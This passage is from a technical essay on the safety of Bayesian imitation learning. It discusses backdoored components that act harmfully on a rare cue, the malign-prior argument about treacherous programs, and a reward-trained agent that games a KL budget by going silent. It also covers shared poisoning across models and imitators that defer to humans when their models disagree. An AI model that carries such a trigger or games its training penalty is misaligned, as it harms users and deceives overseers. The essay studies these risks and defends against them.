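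Under realizability, such steps can't be frequent as long as the person is the one acting. Let hₜ be the total probability that the mixture gives, at step t, to actions she would never take there. The KL divergence from her to the mixture at that step is at least −ln(1 − hₜ). The expected divergences sum to at most ln(1/w_d), where w_d is the prior weight of the component that equals her, so the expected number of steps on which hₜ is ε or more is at most

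ln(1/w_d) / ln(1/(1 − ε))

With 1,000 equally weighted components, the bound allows about ten steps on which actions she would never take have a probability of one half or more. In the bookkeeper example, the nine components that are right about the code have a total weight of 0.9, so the bound allows exactly one step at ε = 0.1, and one occurs.

This is a good bound for a forecaster, but it covers only steps on which the person acts and the mixture predicts. If the mixture acts instead, its first bad action may cause the disaster.

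### Sampling a long run

A Bayes mixture that acts can pick one component at the start and let it choose every action, just as a mixture of language models can let one model write a whole text. This holds if the components assign probabilities only to actions and the mixture updates their weights on its own actions.

So for any kind of run E, such as runs that contain a transfer,

M(E) = w₁P₁(E) + … + w_N P_N(E)

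In one run out of ten, the company has in effect given the tenth component control of its account for the whole run. So the chance of at least one transfer doesn't depend on how many invoices carry the code. If the mixture instead kept the weights at 0.1 and drew a new component for every invoice, that chance would grow with each invoice that carried the code.

| Invoices with the code in one run | Chance of a transfer, weights updated on own actions | Chance of a transfer, weights held at 0.1 |
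|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 10% | 41% |
| 20 | 10% | 88% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.997% |

In a run with 20 such invoices, the expected number of attempted transfers is 2 for both methods. With updated weights, the mixture attempts either none or all 20.

The formula for M(E) implies that the chance of harm in a run is at most ε if the harmful components have a combined weight of at most ε and the others never do harm. In the same discussion as Christiano's comment, Vanessa Kosoy bases a proposal on an assumed upper limit on the weight of malign hypotheses, and concedes that determining this limit isn't easy. Log loss can't determine the limit, because harmful components can predict as well as harmless ones until the cue appears.

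### Updating on the mixture's own actions

Suppose the code appears and the mixture samples the transfer. Bayes' rule then raises the tenth component's weight from 0.1 to 1. Setting a minimum probability for every action doesn't help much. If each of the other nine components gives the transfer a one-in-a-million chance, the tenth's weight still rises to 0.99999. If the bookkeeper had acted instead, the same update would have eliminated the tenth component.

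The mixture's own actions contain no information about the bookkeeper, and on average they don't change the weights. If the mixture draws action a with probability M(a), the expected new weight of component i is

Σ M(a) · vᵢ Pᵢ(a) / M(a) = vᵢ

with the sum running over all the actions. But the weights still move in each particular run, and the tenth component gains in exactly those runs in which it has just done harm. They can also move before any harm is done. If the components' styles differ by 0.01 nats per token, then after the mixture has written a thousand tokens, the component whose style it happened to follow is typically about 10 nats ahead of each rival. One component then controls almost everything the mixture does, and it is the tenth about one time in ten.

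Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of error self-delusion. In their main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and an expert who knows which is which always opens the one with the prize. A model that has learned from the expert can't see where the prize is, so it chooses a box at random. If it then treats its choice as the expert's, it predicts a prize with certainty, even though the correct probability is still one half.

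Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, so that the model updates only on its observations. This works well in the box problem, because a frog in box 1 reveals that the prize is in box 2. They report that a policy built this way converges to the expert's under broad conditions. The problem may also have little effect when the observations already show which task the expert was doing.

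For the bookkeeper's mixture, the remedy would keep the tenth component's weight at 0.1 after a transfer, so one transfer would no longer make the next one certain. But each appearance of the code would then carry a new 10% chance of a transfer, as in the right-hand column of the table. The bank's confirmation of a transfer can't correct the weights, because the ten components disagree only about what the bookkeeper would do. Correcting them would take evidence about her, such as her cancelling the transfer, and by then the money may be gone.

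### Coverage has the same gap

Average log loss can hide large errors on rare responses. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more detailed measure. For a person's distribution P, a model Q and a number K (N in the paper), the uncovered share is the probability that a response drawn from P is at least K times more probable under P than under Q. KL divergence averages ln(P/Q), while the uncovered share measures how often it is large. For K greater than e, the uncovered share is at most KL/(ln K − 1). With a divergence of 1 nat per response, at most 17% of the person's responses are at least a thousand times more probable under P than under the model.

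Chen and colleagues study best-of-K sampling, where a program draws K responses from a model and keeps the one with the highest score. This can succeed only if good responses aren't too rare among the draws, which is what coverage measures. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse, and for large K coverage predicted success better than KL divergence did.

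The two measures can be far apart. Suppose a person takes some action once in 10,000 choices, and a model learns her odds by counting 1,000 recorded choices. There is about a 90% chance that the record doesn't contain the rare action, in which case the model gives it probability zero and the KL divergence is infinite. Yet the model still covers all but one in 10,000 of her responses.

The bookkeeper's mixture has excellent coverage. When the code appears, her actual choice is 1.11 times as probable under her own distribution as under the mixture, so the uncovered share is zero for any K of 2 or more. But coverage, like dominance, concerns the probability of things the person does, so a model can cover all her responses and still give a tenth of its probability to something she would never do.

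If the program draws 16 actions for the invoice, the probability that a transfer goes through depends on the score. If the score always ranks a hold above a transfer, a transfer goes through only when all 16 draws are transfers, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. If the score ranks transfers higher, for example because it rewards closing invoices quickly, one transfer among the 16 is enough, and the probability is 81%.

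### Training an agent to stay close to the mixture

Selecting by a flawed score is a mild version of reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn a high reward. To keep the trained agent close to the original predictive model, developers of language models commonly add a penalty on the KL divergence from the agent to that model. If the bookkeeper's own probabilities were available, this penalty would rule out the transfer, because she gives it probability zero, which would make the divergence infinite. With the mixture in her place, always making the transfer adds ln 10, or 2.30 nats, to the divergence the first time the code appears. If the mixture updates on the agent's actions, every later transfer adds nothing, because the tenth component then has all the weight.

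In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's mixture over all programs has this weakness whoever the demonstrator is. Take any event that hasn't happened yet and any goal, each with a short description. The proof has three steps:

1. For every program in the mixture, there is a variant that behaves identically until the event and pursues the goal from then on.
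2. The variant is longer only by the descriptions of the event and the goal, one number used in the search for a good plan, and a constant. If these take 100 bits, it has at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the original's prior weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes the ratio of their weights.

An agent that starts to pursue the goal when the event occurs therefore incurs at most about 69 nats of KL divergence in total, however long it keeps acting. With more data from the demonstrator, some of these events will have already occurred, but other simple ones will not. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of the shortest description of an event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

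A small experiment also tested this with an ordinary language model, Mixtral-8x7B. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, Mixtral played the student, and the agent earned more reward the more positive the student's replies were. The agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a fixed limit of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Agents with the 20-nat limit learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and an empty reply counted as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The agents used up most of the allowed divergence on the first few silences, after which Mixtral also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts and judged Mixtral's own teaching better than the 20-nat agents' 89% of the time.

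Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind Mixtral's training data shows a teacher repeatedly ignoring a student this way. Since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the agent was more than 10 nats from the people who produced the data even when it was within 10 nats of the model. Their estimate is only a guess about the training data, and Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayes mixture. The experiment does show that an agent can stay close to a predictive model while moving it into a simple pattern that people seldom follow. They note that sampling from the imitator is fairly unlikely to produce such behaviour, so the danger is greatest when something is searching for that behaviour.

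### Malign programs in the universal mixture

The bookkeeper example includes a harmful component by construction, while Solomonoff's mixture includes harmful components because it contains every program. The risk depends on how much weight these components have at the moment of a decision.

Christiano argued in 2016 that it might be a lot. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, restate his argument and try to refute it. Some short programs simulate a universe, and intelligent beings may arise in some of these universes. The beings might work out that a predictor elsewhere could be using their universe as one of its hypotheses. They could then make their universe's output match the data that such a predictor sees, such as a record of human behaviour. The program simulating them would gain weight with every correct prediction, until they inserted a well-timed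 error that served their interests.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the luck involved makes this program too complex. The beings' output would match our data only if they chose our world from all the worlds where an attack might be worthwhile, and then chose the right place in it. A program that drew a world and a place from the same distribution without simulating any beings would explain the data equally well and be simpler, so it would have more weight. Cohen and Hutter add that if the hypothesis about the beings were the simpler one, we should believe it about our own observations too. According to them, Christiano considers his argument possibly correct but not likely to be, for the systems that people will actually build.

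The dispute in the 2021 discussion was about program length. Christiano wrote that if models are a trillion bits long, it wouldn't surprise him if an honest model took 100 bits more to specify than an effective treacherous one. The treacherous model would then have about 10³⁰ times as much prior weight, and the mixture would almost certainly follow it when it deviated. Michael Cohen argued that a treacherous model should be longer, because it has to compute both what the person would do and when to deviate. If it were 10 bits longer, it would have about a thousandth of the honest model's weight. Christiano answered that a part of a program isn't always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. The disagreement remains open because nobody can write these programs down and compare them.

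Wyeth used to think that if the universal mixture gives significant weight to a simulation, we should too, and that this would be correct reasoning and not an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), Wyeth now partly agrees with Christiano. Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that Solomonoff's mixture isn't essential to the worry and that a more general argument can replace that part.

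Cohen and Hutter also give a simpler reason for optimism. No human has ever gained control over all of humanity, so an imitator that did so would be imitating people very badly, and an advanced imitator should imitate them well. This argument is persuasive if the imitator is good in the situations that matter. But the bookkeeper's tenth component imitates perfectly until the code appears, and its record up to then is no evidence of what it will do afterwards.

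### A short list of separately trained models

A pool of ten trained models is much less exposed than a mixture over all programs, because it doesn't contain a harmful variant of every model for every possible event. It includes a harmful component only if training or tampering has produced one, and people can test each model before admitting it.

Suppose each model that passes the tests still has a 1% chance, independently of the others, of being one that responds harmfully to some rare cue. The chance that a pool of ten contains at least one such model is 9.6%, and the chance that six or more have the same fault is about two in ten billion. With equal weights, the indirect ceiling would therefore almost always be low.

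Yet mixing does not lower the average risk. A single model picked at random has a 1% chance of doing harm on its cue. A mixture of ten gives the harmful action on a given cue a probability of 0.1 for each model with that fault. The expected number of such models is also 0.1, so the average risk is again 1%. The mixture is more likely to include a faulty model, but that model is less likely to cause harm than it would be alone. To benefit more from independence, the imitator has to react to disagreement among the models, for instance by using the lowest probability that any model gives or by asking the person for help.

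Independence is also doubtful, because developers train their models on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports how often pairs of models give the same answer when both are wrong. Two related Llama models agreed in 97% of such cases on one collection of tests. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 agreed in more than 99.8%, although their developers have announced no connection between them. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so vetting with tests that select for accuracy, as most do, tends to favor models that make the same mistakes.

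The pattern also appears in larger groups of models. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models got the same 160 of more than 12,000 questions wrong, and on seven of those 160, at least 36 models chose the same wrong answer. Faults in the test caused some of this agreement. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions and finds that they share some wrong answers and give them with high confidence. The sample was small, and not all the comparisons were statistically significant.

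All three studies concern ordinary mistakes, mostly on multiple-choice questions. None measures how often separately trained models share a harmful response to a rare cue, and that rate could be much lower than the rate of shared misconceptions. But the studies make it unsafe to multiply ten small probabilities together. If the models' faults all come from one shared source, such as a set of poisoned web pages in all their training data, the chance that all ten have the same fault is close to the chance that one does. In the example, that is about 1%, not the 10⁻²⁰ that multiplying would give.

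In that case, the models would all agree on the transfer, so the mixture would make it with certainty and there would be no disagreement to serve as a warning. The mixture's regret relative to its best component would be zero, because that component would have made the transfer too.

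## An imitator that asks for help when its models disagree

If an imitator samples its actions from the average of ten equally weighted components, one faulty component will choose the action in the bookkeeper's place one time in ten, even if the other nine would all do something else. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues design an imitator that acts alone only to the extent that its leading components agree. The rest of the time, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

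*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that nearly all learning theory assumes no single mistake does too much harm. Earlier theory of imitation learning made the same assumption by letting the learner start again after every attempt. But a bookkeeper who has emptied an account can't start again, so the imitator of Cohen and colleagues learns in a single run that never resets. It starts untrained, so it asks for help often at first and less as it learns about the demonstrator.

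### How the imitator chooses an action

At every step, the imitator does the following:

1. Compute the components' posterior weights with Bayes' rule, counting only the actions that the demonstrator chose herself.
2. Rank the components by weight. A component belongs to the top set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the components ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any component in the top set gives it, and take the action with that probability.
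4. With the probability left over, θ, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

Leaving the imitator's own actions out of step 1 avoids the self-delusion that Ortega and colleagues described. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far down the ranking the top set reaches, and the set can contain at most 1/α components.

Suppose the top set has two components, and the bookkeeper can pay an invoice now or next week. One component gives these actions probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The imitator pays now with probability 0.6, pays next week with probability 0.3, and asks with probability 0.1.

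With the bookkeeper's ten equally weighted components, any α up to 0.1 puts all ten in the top set. When the reference code appears, nine components assign probability zero to the transfer, and the tenth assigns probability zero to putting the invoice on hold. The minimum probability for each action is therefore zero, so the imitator is certain to ask. The bookkeeper puts the invoice on hold, which eliminates the faulty tenth component. After this one question, the imitator handles such invoices itself.

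A larger α makes the imitator less careful. With α at 0.2, the top set contains five of the ten tied components. If the tenth is among them, the imitator asks for help; otherwise it puts the invoice on hold. With α above 0.5, the top set has only one member. If the tie-breaking picks the tenth component, the imitator makes the transfer.

A correct component can block a harmful action even if heavily outnumbered. In Christiano's example, the mixture gives the catastrophic action a probability of 0.999, but the minimum across the top set is zero, as long as α is small enough for that set to include the one correct hypothesis.

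### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tried the algorithm on the travel agency, with 3¹² = 531,441 possible agents and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. Each run lasted 32,768 steps, and a client wanted a recommendation on about three eighths of them. Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator asked the agent an average of 486.75 ± 52.63 times per run, which is roughly 4% of the recommendations.

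No client left in any of the runs. A client leaves once some other set of odds makes the recommendations he has received more than 100 times as likely as the odds he wants would make them. A client who wants only Michelin-starred restaurants leaves after the first recommendation without a star.

With α this small, the imitator stays cautious for a long time. The posterior weights printed for step 1,000 of one run imply that the agent had answered 44 questions about the second client. For one combination of the four yes-or-no answers, the leading component gave a probability of 0.222. The lowest probability in the top set, 0.111, came from a component with about one four-millionth of the leading component's weight. The same weights imply that the imitator would still have asked about 63% of this client's requests.

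### The five theorems

All five theorems assume realizability. Let w be the prior weight of the component that equals the demonstrator, A the number of possible actions, and

S = A · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

1. The expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most S, so the probability of asking tends to zero.
2. The true component stays in the top set at every step with probability at least 1 − α/w.
3. If it does stay, the imitator's own choices converge to the demonstrator's. At each step, add up the differences, over all actions, between her probabilities and the minimums in step 3 of the algorithm. The expected sum of the cubes of these totals is at most S/(1 − α/w).
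4. If it does stay, the KL divergence from the imitator to the demonstrator over the first t steps is at most S^(1/3) · t^(2/3) / (1 − α/w)² + ln(1/(1 − α/w)).
5. Events that are unlikely enough under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the imitator. Let p be the probability of some event within t steps if the demonstrator always acts. Let q be the probability that the event happens with the imitator running and the true component in the top set throughout. Then, with Z = t²S/(27p),

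q ≤ t²S / ( ln Z − 3 ln ln(1 + Z^(1/3)) )³

The last two theorems also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. For example, the condition fails if clients leave when they learn that a machine picked their restaurant.

The first theorem doesn't limit the total number of questions. If θ were 1/√t at step t, the sum of its cubes over all steps would be about 2.6, but the imitator would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and never stop asking.

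The proof of the second is short. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the reciprocal of the true component's weight doesn't rise in expectation. The reciprocal starts at 1/w, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/α is at most α/w. Until then the true component's weight is above α, which keeps it in the top set.

The fourth and fifth theorems rest on a simple inequality. Let d(a) be the demonstrator's probability for action a. If the true component is in the top set, the minimum for a can't exceed d(a). The imitator also asks with probability θ, and then the demonstrator takes action a with probability d(a). In total,

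probability of a with the imitator running ≤ (1 + θ) · d(a)

Suppose the bookkeeper's true probabilities in the two-component example are 0.7 and 0.3. The probability of payment next week is then 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33, exactly 1.1 times her own 0.3.

Averaging does not impose this ceiling. With it, an action that the demonstrator would never take has probability zero, whatever the other components predict. The ceiling also allows the fourth theorem to limit the KL divergence from imitator to demonstrator, which would be infinite if the imitator gave even one such action a positive probability. A Bayes mixture's guarantee limits only the divergence in the other direction. Cohen and colleagues summarise the difference by saying that there may be events that only the demonstrator would cause, but none that only the imitator would.

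### The size of the constants

The table gives the quantities in the theorems for the travel agency and for a pool of 100 equally weighted language models, assuming that one of them equals the demonstrator.

| | Travel agency | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 531,441 | 100 |
| Possible actions | 17 | 50,000 |
| α | 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Limit on the chance of ever dropping the true component | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 1% |
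| S | 2 × 10⁵⁰ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |

The second theorem gives useful numbers in both cases, but the bounds that contain S are far too large to be useful. The sum of θ³ can't exceed the number of steps, so a limit of 1.2 × 10²⁰ rules nothing out until the imitator has written more than that many tokens, which would take almost four million years at a million tokens a second. For the travel agency, the bound on the expected number of questions in 32,768 steps is 6 × 10¹⁹, and the imitator asked 487.

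The fifth theorem is no better. For a 1,000-token reply from the language models, it limits q to less than 1 only if p is below about e^(−490,000,000). A much better limit follows from θ being at most 1, which means the imitator can at most double the demonstrator's probability for each token. This gives q ≤ 2¹⁰⁰⁰ · p, which is still useless because it limits q to less than 1 only if p is below about 10⁻³⁰¹.

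The factor α⁻³ comes from an indirect proof. Cohen and colleagues first show that a mixture of the n highest-ranked components converges to the truth, with a total expected squared error of at most 6/w + 3. Each component in the top set has at least a share α of the mixture, so bounding its error means dividing by that share, which contributes α⁻² once the error is squared. Adding up the errors of as many as 1/α components contributes the third factor. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α unfortunate and don't know whether a better proof could improve it. θ is cubed because the imitator gets evidence only when it asks.

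For one important kind of event, the inequality with 1 + θ gives a much better limit directly. Suppose that, whatever has happened before, the demonstrator takes a harmful action with probability at most ε at any step. With the true component in the top set, the imitator's probability of harm at each step is at most 2ε. Over T steps, the chance of any harmful action is therefore at most

2εT + α/w

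With ε at one in a billion and a million steps, the first term is 0.2%, and S doesn't appear at all. This lets us predict part of the travel agency result. The agent never sends a client who insists on Michelin stars to a restaurant without a star, so the imitator could do so only if the true component had dropped out of the top set. The chance of that is at most about one in 190 million.

This limit doesn't cover events that build up over many ordinary steps. The probability that the agent recommends a vegetarian place to one client 30 times in a row might be (2/3)³⁰, or 5 in a million. If θ were 0.1 throughout, the imitator could make this up to 1.1³⁰ times as likely, or 9 in 100,000. The fifth theorem has to allow for the worst such sequence, including one in which the imitator asks far more often than usual.

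### How many questions are unavoidable

In some cases, an imitator has to ask many questions. In the discussion that Michael Cohen opened in 2021, Christiano extended his example of N hypotheses and N decisions. On one decision, all the wrong hypotheses predict the same catastrophe. On each of the others, the correct action is catastrophic according to a different wrong hypothesis. The imitator can't tell these N decisions apart, so Christiano concluded that it must ask about all of them, and that the number of questions grows like 1/w. The imitator therefore can't achieve the ln(1/w) of Bayesian prediction. Cohen agreed that no method could do better in this case, and said that his own bound was worse.

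But he considered the example very unrealistic. Each wrong hypothesis makes its mistake at a different time, so each answer eliminates few of them. If half of the remaining wrong hypotheses failed on each answer, 20 answers would reduce a million of them to one. Cohen and colleagues similarly argue that training the imitator on a stretch of the demonstrator's actions before it starts to act can raise the true component's weight exponentially, if the components disagree early on. The new weight can then replace w in the theorems.

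Kosoy replied to Christiano with a rule under which the imitator asks less often. The rule applies when the demonstrator has two possible actions and always does the same thing in the same situation, the harmful hypotheses together have a prior weight of at most ε, and the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ. For each action, the imitator adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. It takes the action with the larger total if the totals differ by more than ε or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks. The number of questions is then on the order of ln(1/ε) + ε/δ.

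In the bookkeeper example with ε = 0.1, the hold has a weight of 0.9 and the transfer 0.1, so the imitator puts the invoice on hold without asking. Christiano accepted that the rule settles the number of questions for predictable demonstrators, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also asked whether deferring is always safe. Many systems might stop and ask at the same moment, with too few people available to answer.

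### When no component equals the demonstrator

Cohen and colleagues name realizability and the need for a good α as the main weaknesses of their results, and acknowledge that there will always be some mismatch between a model and a real person. They conjecture that if the pool's best approximation of the person rarely produces certain bad events, the imitator will rarely produce them too.

A small change to the bookkeeper example shows how this can fail. Suppose she pays ordinary invoices now with probability 0.7 and next week with probability 0.3, and no component matches her on every invoice. The tenth component uses the same probabilities for ordinary invoices, but still makes the transfer when an invoice contains the code. The nine harmless components put invoices with the code on hold, as she would, but pay ordinary invoices now with probability 0.6 and next week with probability 0.4.

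With α at 10⁻⁴, the imitator at first asks about one ordinary invoice in ten. Each answer puts the tenth component an average of 0.022 nats further ahead of the nine harmless ones. After about 430 answers, or 4,300 invoices, the harmless components have typically fallen 9.2 nats behind and dropped out of the top set. If one invoice in a million carries the code, the code has almost certainly not appeared yet. The imitator now follows the tenth component alone and never asks again, so when the code does appear, the imitator makes the transfer with certainty.

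By expected log loss, the harmless components are the better approximation, because the tenth has infinite loss on an invoice with the code. So the conjecture can't hold for every pool if approximations are ranked by log loss. The imitator stopped asking for help because only one component was left and there was nothing for it to disagree with, even though that component did not match the bookkeeper's behavior.

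Part of the theory holds without realizability. For any action, the minimum probability can't exceed the probability given by any member of the top set. So if some component in the top set takes harmful actions with probability at most ε, the same bound applies to the imitator when it acts on its own, and when it asks for help, the demonstrator chooses the action. The difficulty is keeping a harmless component in the top set. The second theorem ensures that the true component stays there, but a component that only approximates it can keep losing weight indefinitely.

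With a short list of trained models, all of them can stay in the top set permanently. The bookkeeper's imitator could then never make the transfer on its own as long as one of the ten components gave it zero probability. It would also ask about one ordinary invoice in ten forever, since no answer could remove a component. For text, the number of questions could be a heavy burden. If the minimums left over 5% of the probability at each token, the imitator would ask about 50 questions in a reply of 1,000 tokens.

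### Agreement among some of the models

Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, replace the assumption that one model is the true one with the assumption that at least s of k models are safe. Nobody has to know which ones. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output from it.
2. Compute the probability that every model gives this output. Accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest values divided by the average of all k.
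3. If the output fails, try again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

For any set of harmful outputs, the algorithm's chance of producing one is at most R times the average chance under the s safest models. The proof doesn't require a definition of harm or any information about how the models work. With s = 1 and R = 1, the algorithm produces each output with the lowest probability any model gives it. This is Cohen, Hutter and Nanda's rule applied to the whole pool, except that the algorithm abstains instead of asking for help.

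A larger s allows the imitator to ask much less often. With the ten components of the last example, s = 5 and R = 1, an imitator that asks the bookkeeper whenever the algorithm abstains asks about 2% of ordinary invoices instead of 10%. On an invoice with the code, it chooses the hold with probability 0.8 and otherwise asks. It never makes the transfer, which would be possible only if at least six of the ten components had the same fault. Kalai and colleagues therefore expect more protection against backdoors, which an attacker has to plant in many models, than against jailbreaks, because some jailbreak prompts already work on many models.

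The method works best for short outputs, because even harmless language models may overlap very little on long ones. Kalai and colleagues call this a crucial limitation. Two models whose replies differ by 0.01 nats on each of 1,000 tokens, as in the earlier example, overlap by at most 8%. With k = 2 and s = 1, each round then fails at least 92% of the time. Fifty rounds could reduce the chance of abstaining to about 1.5%, but would raise the limit on the risk fiftyfold.

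*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a variant that always produces an output. If every round fails, it returns one of the rejected outputs that had the highest chances of acceptance. This suits a service that has to answer, but an imitator that can ask its demonstrator for help has less reason to use an output on which its models disagreed.

### Training an agent against the minimum, and neural versions

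Developers can also use the minimum instead of the mixture when they apply a KL penalty to keep a reward-seeking agent close to a person. Cohen and colleagues propose this in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. If the true component is in the top set, the minimum for each action is no higher than the person's probability. The agent's KL divergence from the minimums is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. The first transfer added only 2.30 nats to the divergence from the bookkeeper's mixture, but it would make the divergence from the minimums infinite.

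Sometimes the minimum is zero for every action, as when the code appears, and then no agent can stay within any finite limit. Cohen and colleagues would let the agent decline to act and ask for help. They also accept that an agent restricted to actions a person might take could achieve less than an unrestricted one.

For a pool of ten trained models with a common vocabulary, taking minimums requires about as much computation as averaging. The full version, which Cohen and colleagues call intractable, keeps a posterior over a class of models large enough to include one that matches the person. In 2024 they knew of no leading language model whose training reflected this approach, and they said new ideas may be necessary.

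Simpler methods that ask for help existed before the theory. In 2017, Zhang and Cho trained a separate model to predict a driving imitator's errors, and the imitator asked for help when the predicted error was too high. In 2019, Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer had an imitator defer to the demonstrator when an ensemble of imitators disagreed enough, and found that this made it more robust. Cohen and colleagues note that these experiments took place in environments that restart.

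An ensemble could stand in for the top set, and Cohen and colleagues think this may be a step in the right direction. But if a mistake could be catastrophic, they would first want good reason to believe that the ensemble includes every important possibility about the person. Ten networks trained on the same records might all omit the same possibility, and the imitator would then not ask for help because the networks would not disagree.
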